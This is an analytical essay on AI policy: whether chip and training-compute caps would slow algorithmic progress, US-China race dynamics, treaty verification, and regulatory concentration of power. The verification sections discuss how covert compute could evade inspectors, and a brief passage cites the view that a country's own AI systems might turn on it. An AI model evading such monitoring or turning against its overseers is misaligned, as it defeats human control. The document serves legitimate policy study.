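In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much the size of a training run matters. They tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

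Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs.

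Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate how much more slowly algorithms improve when training runs stay the same size. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year. For runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one discovery, the Transformer.

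The weak point in Gundlach and colleagues' study is the extrapolation. They ran experiments only up to about 10^18 FLOP and projected the results across as many as five orders of magnitude. They also left out the training that teaches models to reason at length, which has been one of the largest recent advances.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a representative training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. With both, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year.

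That is even slower than Forethought's figure, but the importance of data counts against chip limits, because researchers can find many data improvements by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Patel and Han caution that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything.

These low figures also measure how well each year's methods work in small models, but researchers invented many of those methods while their access to compute was growing. To learn what they could have discovered without that growth, Barnett (2025) traced 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. About half of the original experiments would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more compute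 than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies keep secret, so it may understate how much compute research takes. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would use them more carefully. The compute used to develop a typical new method has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, so a limit on chips would slow research more than it would have in the past.

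Barnett's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. The inventors of the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, but most of the benefit appeared years later, in far larger training runs. A limit on chips might not stop the next discovery of that kind, but it would keep developers from getting most of its benefit.

US export controls restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best chips, yet its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a leading Meta model, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The most valuable methods DeepSeek used work best at large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, even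 though they can copy what others publish.

### Whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips

If AI systems take over AI research, a company could have millions of automated researchers but too few chips for their experiments. The researchers might cope by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are.

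Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would make a chip limit easy to work around. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

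They had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which makes the estimate near zero especially fragile. The study shows that the question is important, but its data are too limited to answer it.

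In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents doing research were limited more by poor judgment than by a lack of chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents got much faster chips for the same projects. Their average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 because they still designed poor experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

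Both studies came out before GPT-6 Astra, and agents' judgment is likely to improve. Compute would then become the scarcer resource, and AIs doing research would need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. In an online discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, one reader estimated that having a fifth of the chips would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers, but 3.5 times slower once AI did all the research. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Chip limits might therefore slow recursive self-improvement more than they slow research today.

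In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of the tasks AI can complete as growing in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the rate of progress. But they assume that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute, which rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone. Their forecast therefore shows what would follow if chips are the bottleneck, but is not independent evidence that they are.

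### Why a fixed threshold weakens

As training runs grow, more of them cross any fixed FLOP threshold. But training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year, so eventually a developer can do it without crossing the threshold. California's law might then not cover a model as capable as those it covers today, and a treaty might permit a model it was meant to prevent.

The table shows how long this would take for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now. The middle column gives the time until it fits under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, could train it in a year at 30% of peak speed.

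| Yearly growth in efficiency | Fits under 10^24 FLOP | Fits on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.57× (Patel and Han, small models) | 10 years | 14 years |
| 3× | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60× (MIRI, catch-up) | 1 year | 19 months |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that governments could lower the threshold, but would then have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be hopeless. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small, legal clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

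A dangerous model would be much harder to contain once someone had trained it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the trained model. The files for the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

For these reasons, Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also need to restrict some research. Forethought thinks research bans may be less necessary than the treaty proposal assumes, because efficiency would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing. Who is right depends on which row of the table best describes a world with a cap. The fast rates come from years when compute was growing and developers could copy ever larger models, so they probably exaggerate the danger. But even if efficiency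 improved only threefold a year, the treaty's limit would need to be lowered within about four years.

### Slowing algorithms or slowing chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* would keep adding chips and hold back algorithms. Forethought notes that in the scenario, training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035. Most of the improvement in AI would come from larger clusters, which inspectors can count. Developers would already have tried known methods at enormous scale, so little capability would be left to discover just by building a bigger model.

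A secret project would also fall far behind. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track 98.5% of existing chips. The untracked 1.5% of chips sold by the end of 2025 would amount to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. That run would be a millionth of the size of the legal runs of 2035.

The drawback is that a breakthrough made after researchers had spent years avoiding better algorithms could be much larger, because many easy discoveries might remain and whoever made one could apply it to a vast stock of chips. Forethought gives the example of a method that triples efficiency today but would improve it 100-fold in larger future training runs. It also doubts that governments could keep such methods hidden, because a good method is more obvious in a larger run. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer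 would outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

Plan A* would restrict chips instead and let algorithms improve. Its proponent claimed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years but gave no calculation. A rough one is possible. The AI Futures Project supposes that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, about four years from now. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the current best guess, it would increase about 6 million-fold by then. If the supply of chips froze completely, better algorithms would have to provide the whole increase.

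| Yearly growth in efficiency during the freeze | Years until the same effective compute | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10× | 7 | 3 years |
| 3× | 14 | 10 years |
| 1.9× | 25 | 21 years |
| 1.57× | 35 | 31 years |

The claim therefore holds only if a freeze slowed algorithmic progress from about tenfold a year to roughly 2.3-fold or less. The small-scale experiments are consistent with such a slowdown, but they don't show that it would happen. Any new chips would shorten the delay, and so would AI that could do its own research on existing chips.

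Restricting chips still seems better than Plan A. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, limiting chips slows the growth of compute and the progress of algorithms, while Plan A would have governments supply the compute that makes new algorithms easier to find. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, both plans would have to suppress research directly, and Plan A would have to do so with far more chips in the world.

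### Restricting publication

An online commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario thought that restricting giant clusters would give people more time but might not be enough to prevent extinction. The commenter's concern was that if researchers remain free to share ideas, somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to make it a crime to share advanced AI knowledge with anyone except researchers with security clearances, and wanted the United States and China to place officials in each other's laboratories.

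The secrecy rules for nuclear weapons and military radar are precedents for restricting the publication of AI research. But AI has advanced largely because researchers published their discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built their businesses on the Transformer, an architecture that Google published.

Plan A instead recommends making almost all research public. One of its authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, in addition to the usual reasons not to restrict speech. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each country could run it in secret. The deal would then survive only if both governments feared the technology enough not to run it. A third thought a small laboratory was unlikely to build superintelligence without huge computing power, since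 about 90% of algorithmic progress had depended on scale.

The last reply relies too much on the past. Gundlach and colleagues' 88% figure describes language models up to 2023 and cannot rule out a different kind of AI that needs far less compute. But a publication ban is also a poor defense against that kind of AI. It would slow universities and open-model developers the most, while frontier companies, which already keep many methods secret, could continue their own research. Public research also gives outsiders a chance to notice that a dangerous method is close to being developed.

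Governments could restrict research on algorithms, but they would have trouble checking on each other. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that governments may not open classified programs to rivals. Few people can advance the frontier, so it would be hard to recruit them in secret, but secret projects would no longer need them once AI could do the research.

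### What happens when a cap ends

Opponents of caps often say that a cap creates an overhang, so progress would jump when it ended. Three things could accumulate during a cap, and they would not all be ready at the same time.

| What accumulates | Policy that causes it | How soon developers could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unused chips | A cap on training runs while chip production continues | Days to months |
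| Unbuilt chips | A limit on chip production | About 2 years for a large data center, 4–5 for a new chip factory |
| Untried methods | Any limit on large experiments, or on research | As fast as researchers can test them on the chips available |

The objection is strongest when the number of chips keeps growing. If the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP ended, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could finish a training run 3,500 times larger than the limit allowed in 90 days. Training runs usually grow fivefold a year, so that increase would normally take about five years.

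This objection is much weaker against a limit on chip production. Companies might save money and draw up plans while they waited, but they would still have to build factories before they could train models on the additional chips. Better chip designs could make the rebound steeper. Performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, and at that rate the same money might buy about 54 times as much computing power after ten years. Chip designers would probably make less progress than that with few chips to sell, and governments would have years of warning while the factories were being built.

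Untried methods are the hardest to judge at small scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, and researchers under a cap on computing power might set aside equally important ideas because they looked useless in small models. When the cap ended, they could test a decade's worth of such ideas, and if they also had a large stock of idle chips, the advances could come very quickly.

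A sudden jump after a cap ended would usually bring AI no further than it would have got without the cap, but people would have less time to react to each advance. Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually, unless the agreement collapsed. The risk of collapse is a reason to limit chips as well as training runs.

### Measurements that would help decide

The most useful experiment would repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons in much larger runs, at 10^22 FLOP or more, and include better data and reasoning training. If recent methods saved as much compute in small runs as in large ones, fixed thresholds would weaken quickly and chip limits would not delay AI progress for long. If most of the savings appeared only in large runs, a cap would work better than is usually estimated.

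Developers could also measure how much a compute shortage slows research. A company could give randomly chosen teams half their usual compute for several months and compare how much each team improved efficiency. It could run the same test with AI agents, varying the number of agents and their compute separately. These experiments would give a far better estimate of whether researchers can substitute for chips than 27 observations of company spending.

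Disclosure alone could close other gaps. Companies know how much compute they use for experiments, including failed ones, and for training models after pretraining, but outside researchers mostly have to guess. Evaluators with access to a company's records could publish totals without revealing its methods, and regulators could then check each year whether a threshold still covered the models they were worried about.

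## Whether those who slow down are overtaken

The most common objection to slowing down is that somebody else won't, since a limit on chips or training binds only those who accept it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. A joint congressional report on Chinese AI models, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warns of a more gradual defeat. Its foreword compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. The committee chairmen write that removing such technology later takes years and costs billions.

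The objection that those who slow down are overtaken can be about companies or about countries. A rule for every American developer would largely answer it for companies, but a country that slows alone has a foreign rival that its courts cannot restrain. Bessent was talking about countries, so his argument counts against such a rule only if the rule would make the United States lose its lead over China.

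### A small game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. Winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth 20, and an even race or a joint slowdown is worth 60 to each. If either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The table shows one country's expected value.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This country races | 100(1 − p) | 60(1 − p) |
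| This country slows | 60 | 20(1 − p) |

Racing is always the better choice if the rival races, because the danger exists either way and 60 is better than 20. If the rival slows down, racing is better only when p is below 40%, because 100(1 − p) must be more than 60.

If the risk of catastrophe is below 40%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At Hubinger's figure of 10%, each would get 60 from a joint slowdown and only 54 from an even race, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above 40%, each does better by slowing down, but only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. If p is the risk of catastrophe and q is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing is the better choice when q is greater than 2(1 − p)/(3p). A country that puts the risk at 50% would need to be 67% sure of its rival, while one that puts it at 80% would need to be only 17% sure.

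Bessent's remark suggests that losing is worth nothing. Lowering the value of losing from 20 to 0 doesn't change the 40% threshold, but at a 50% risk a country would need 75% trust to slow down, up from 67%.

Inspections can partly replace trust. Suppose a country that cheats on a joint slowdown has a probability d of being caught early enough for its rival to resume an even race. Cheating is worth (100 − 40d)(1 − p). At a 10% risk of catastrophe, keeping the agreement is the better choice if d is above 83%, and at a 30% risk, if d is above 36%. Governments that consider the danger modest could therefore still keep a deal, but only with very good inspectors.

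The game leaves out several things that matter. Real governments disagree about p, and slowing down has its own risks. Governments can also slow down a little, watch what the other side does and change course. The game assumes the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, although a country far ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety. Most importantly, it assumes the two countries start level, but the United States and China do not.

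### How far ahead the United States is

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American models on the market, and further behind those American companies have not released. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as frontier models. It also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

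Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues, in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that if Chinese developers learn so much from American models, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, the United States could require its companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

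He is probably right that China would slow down, but it could still catch up. Copying can bring a follower level with the leader, but after that it has to make its own discoveries. A short American slowdown would therefore shrink the lead, while a long one could give China time to overtake the United States.

The American lead in chips is larger. David Feith, a former US national security official, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He says Huawei's latest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

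China's chip total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 2 million, or a tenth of the world's stock. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives China 4.6 million AI accelerators at that date and the United States 14.3 million. Part of the difference between the two estimates for China may come from counting chips rather than computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats this uncertainty as a reason for the US government to monitor cloud companies more closely.

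CSIS also argues that the amount of computing power a country can put behind one laboratory matters most. China has had a national network for pooling computing power since 2022, but scattered chips are much less useful for a large training run because they must constantly exchange data.

### Safety rules and export controls

Scott Alexander, who also wrote *Introducing Plan A*, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that safety rules would cost too little to affect the race. He put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, worth one to two years. He estimated the cost of the laws under discussion, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities might cost $25 million, or 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delays and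 staff would bring the cost closer to 1%. Outside audits and location checks for chips might add another 1%. America's largest model would then be 9.8 times the size of China's instead of 10 times.

Alexander thought export controls mattered far more. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The last column of the table converts each ratio between the two countries' additions into time, assuming that their largest training runs differ by the same ratio and grow fivefold a year.

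| Export policy | Compute added by the US for each unit added by China | Rough American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls without smuggling | 31 | 26 months |
| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 17 months |
| Sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 | 5 months |

By the same conversion, a 2% increase in the cost of training is worth about four and a half days.

These leads are in hardware, and the gap between models is smaller because Chinese developers copy. Even so, the comparison shows that US policy is inconsistent. In December 2025, the government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Steve Bannon told Semafor that officials could not reject oversight by invoking a "march-or-die race for AI supremacy while simultaneously arming that very enemy". Nvidia replied that its chips are not weapons and that American security benefits when approved businesses buy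 American. Semafor expected China to stay behind in building the huge clusters used to train frontier models.

Smuggling also continues. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Some go to universities, and others pass through Southeast Asia. The paper also maps the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny. The US agency responsible for stopping this trade has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, according to Alexander.

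One reply Alexander considers is that small costs might add up, especially if his estimate were ten times too low. Ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would reduce the American advantage 2.6-fold, or by about seven months on the conversion above. That is no longer trivial, but selling China advanced chips would reduce the advantage more.

Others say that controls teach Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, or push China to make its own. He answers that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that China will build its own chip industry in any case. He adds that safety rules might even help the United States, since better data center security keeps out spies and location checks would expose smugglers.

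His argument is convincing for disclosure, testing and audits, but some of the 2026 proposals would slow companies down rather than add to their expenses. Lifland estimates that Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is a large part of a lead measured in months, and an indefinite pause by the United States alone would eventually eliminate any lead.

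IFP wants the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time and leverage to manage automated AI research. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against copying American models. This is a sensible way to make a modest slowdown possible, provided the government uses the extra time for safety.

### What China might agree to

Bessent sounded more certain than the evidence allows that China would never slow down. In mid-2026, China's top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organization for AI cooperation, according to Semafor. Such an organization might do nothing to slow development, but it would give Washington and Beijing somewhere to discuss slowing down. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's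 *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

The Fudan University analysts in Shanghai who wrote about Anthropic's June proposal were skeptical of a pause. They argued that models change so quickly that several generations could pass while governments negotiated, and that an agreement could not cover thousands of startups, universities and open-source projects. They also pointed out that eight American technology companies had agreed in May to deploy AI on the US military's classified networks. China would have as much trouble checking how AI is used on those networks as the United States would have checking a Chinese military laboratory.

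Alexander thinks that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence. He thinks they accept being one or two years behind in models and hope to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers competing in ways other than reaching the frontier first, partly because of industry constraints. If this is right, China is less likely to rush toward superintelligence while America slows. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence also has less reason to give up anything to prevent it.

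*Introducing Plan A* explains that *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes China would sign the deal because it is losing, so a verified tie would be an improvement. One critic replied that China might accept equality but never a deal that kept America ahead, and another doubted that America would give up its lead. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### What inspectors could see

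*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods a country can use to check on its rival without permission, as well as methods that require access.

| What to check | Main methods | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chips | Auditors in factories, sales records | Chips resold under false names |
| Large data centers | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | What the chips are computing |
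| Use of declared chips | Network taps, devices on or near the chips, inspectors | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work |
| Hidden clusters | Electricity records, informants, intelligence | Sites that resemble ordinary factories |
| New algorithms | Interviews, published research | Secret research that needs few chips |

Satellite images are useful partly because companies' own statements are unreliable. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, compared images of several sites, including one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. It recommends using satellite images alongside other methods, since they cannot show whether the chips inside a building are used to train a model or to serve customers.

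Electricity use makes large computing sites easier to detect than small ones. A million H100-equivalents would need about as much power as a large power plant produces. Ten thousand would need only 11 megawatts, an amount many factories use. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would need about as much as a few homes at peak demand.

To find out what declared chips are doing, inspectors could install network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the connections between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. The connections between chips inside the data center matter most for detecting a training run, but they are harder to tap because they carry far more data.

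Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. That is a small amount by the industry's standards. Timing is a bigger problem, because the equipment may not be ready by the time Amodei fears misaligned agents could do serious harm.

### The chips inspectors might not find

Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, based on the size of data centers and the customer records of suppliers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare.

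The authors also estimated how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. If the United States carried out the plan competently, they thought with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China might hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million. For comparison, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million today.

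In the version of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 AI chips. At 30% of peak speed, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days. That would be dangerous now, but the authors think a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly. Their main reason is that the legal projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the hidden one.

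In an online discussion, one of the authors put the chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without detection at around 10%. The same author thought it much more likely, at around 50%, that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

Critics mainly dispute how long the hidden chips would remain harmless, since a far more efficient algorithm could make even a small cluster dangerous. One pointed out that, by some estimates, a human brain performs about as many operations per second as a single H100, and asked what would stop a secret project from building something brainlike. An author replied that people have long tried and failed to copy the brain, and that sudden breakthroughs with so little computing power are rare.

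Plan A's openness makes the risk of being overtaken harder to dismiss. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, researchers find a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and news of it quickly spreads around the world. Plan A acknowledges that such a breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Forethought adds that a project could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using all the published methods that the agreement had banned.

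The smuggling figures are another reason to be cautious about the 98.5%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 3% of the world's stock then, and its highest equals 8%. Both are well above the 1.5% that Plan A expects governments to miss. The comparison is not quite fair, because under a deal Chinese officials could declare smuggled chips, and inspectors would have more access than customs officers have now. Those 660,000 chips would also be only 0.3% of the scenario's stock in 2029. But if smuggling grew as fast as the legal trade, inspectors would start with a much larger problem than Plan A assumes.

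### Treaties that held and treaties that lapsed

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws lessons for AI from a dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions differed only on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory every year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. Inspections were needed because instruments of the time could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That summer, the two countries agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

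An AI agreement might follow the pattern of the partial nuclear test ban. Governments could limit large data centers, which they can see, and leave algorithms alone. Many critics want more than that, but the test ban is also limited and is still in force.

| Agreement | How countries checked it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Detection from a distance | Still in force |
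| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles (1987) | Inspections until 2001, satellites | Ended in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating |
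| START treaties (1991 and 2010) | Inspections, satellites, exchanges of data | Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Inspections of nuclear sites | The US left in 2018, although inspectors reported that Iran was complying |

The Soviet biological weapons program is a warning against relying on promises. Iran's case shows that good inspections are not enough either, because a government can leave a deal even when the other side is keeping it. In the game, inspections reduce the reward for secret cheating but don't stop a country from racing openly.

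Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. The Fudan University analysts object that missiles changed slowly, while AI models change within months or weeks. This is a good objection to a treaty that lists forbidden models or abilities. It applies less to a limit on chips, which can still be counted as they improve.

Kokotajlo also thinks that, under current conditions, a country's own AI systems would more likely than not turn on it, whereas its nuclear missiles are very unlikely to. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to hold back even if the other cheated, and the game leaves that reason out.

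He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though their governments distrusted each other and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together like this, instead of leaders signing a treaty and going home. Regular contact could help them resolve ambiguous evidence before it led to a crisis. But the wartime allies were already under attack by a common enemy, and the American and Chinese governments do not yet agree that AI is one.

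Plan A would also prepare for the agreement to fail. Each country would put its newest data centers where the other could destroy them, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The aim is that neither could use the computing power built during the slowdown to win a renewed race, which would make openly leaving the deal less attractive. But an attack might come too late to stop a secret breakout. Forethought warns that a project with enough computing power could reach superintelligence within a week. A government would have to detect the breakout, trust its evidence and attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centers before then.

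## Whether a slowdown concentrates power

People on both sides of the argument over a slowdown fear concentrated power. Those who want a slowdown think unchecked growth in computing power will leave a few companies, or one country, far more capable than everyone else. Their opponents think the licenses, inspectors and private agreements needed for a slowdown would also concentrate power. Altman has expressed both fears. In August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he worried that a handful of companies or people might control AI. He thought people frightened of AI escaping human control could cause this by deciding to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

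The rising cost of staying at the frontier supports the first fear. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of a frontier training run more than triples every year, because training compute grows much faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys. A company that could just afford a $200 million run would need about $7.4 billion three years later, so most competitors will drop out even if governments do nothing.

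Matching an older model gets cheaper every year, so newcomers can still follow some way behind the leader. That may be enough in an ordinary market, but it would help little if the leader's AI had begun to improve itself.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain, with his proposals of November 30. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said they would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

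Safety testing could burden small AI companies more than large ones. Scott Alexander estimated that testing a model for dangerous capabilities might cost $25 million. That is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace, but 5% for a company with revenue of $500 million, and more money than many startups have.

How much this matters depends on who has to pay. The table lists several rules and the developers each would exempt. The last column gives the cost of renting chips for the largest exempt training run, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30% of its peak speed.

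| Rule | What is exempt | Chip rental for a run of that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Runs up to 10^26 FLOP; also, from the main duties, companies with revenue below $500 million | $185 million |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Runs up to 10^25 FLOP | $19 million |
| Aguirre's federal register | Runs up to 10^25 FLOP | $19 million |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Runs up to 10^22 FLOP, on no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | $19,000 |

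Sacks's objection is weak when applied to the two state laws. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported California's revenue exemption to protect startups. The objection is much stronger when applied to the draft treaty, under which a university group might need an international body's approval to spend $20,000 on chips.

Amodei's bill is for frontier developers, so Congress would have to decide which developers qualify and how to treat a business that adapts someone else's large model. Aguirre would count the computation that went into the original model, so the business might have to register even if its own changes took almost no computation. If Congress counted the same way, Sacks would be right about custom models.

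Exempting small developers is also risky. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. The risk grows as better algorithms let developers with smaller budgets build models with dangerous abilities.

LawAI, a legal research institute, defends computing-power thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, and compares their arbitrariness to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66. It also accepts that governments will have to update them. But each time a government lowered the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities, the rules would reach smaller companies. The government could reduce the burden on those companies by paying for their tests.

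Sacks had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Commercial aviation, Amodei's model for AI testing, is extremely safe, and two manufacturers build most of the world's large passenger jets. Even without safety regulation, the cost of designing a jet would keep most newcomers out, as the cost of a training run does in AI.

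Developers outside the United States also have reason to worry that their American competitors could write the rules for them. All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those standards became a condition of selling AI in the United States, a Canadian or French developer would have to follow them. An international standards body would give other countries a say, but only if governments rather than the largest companies appointed its members.

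### When competitors agree to slow down

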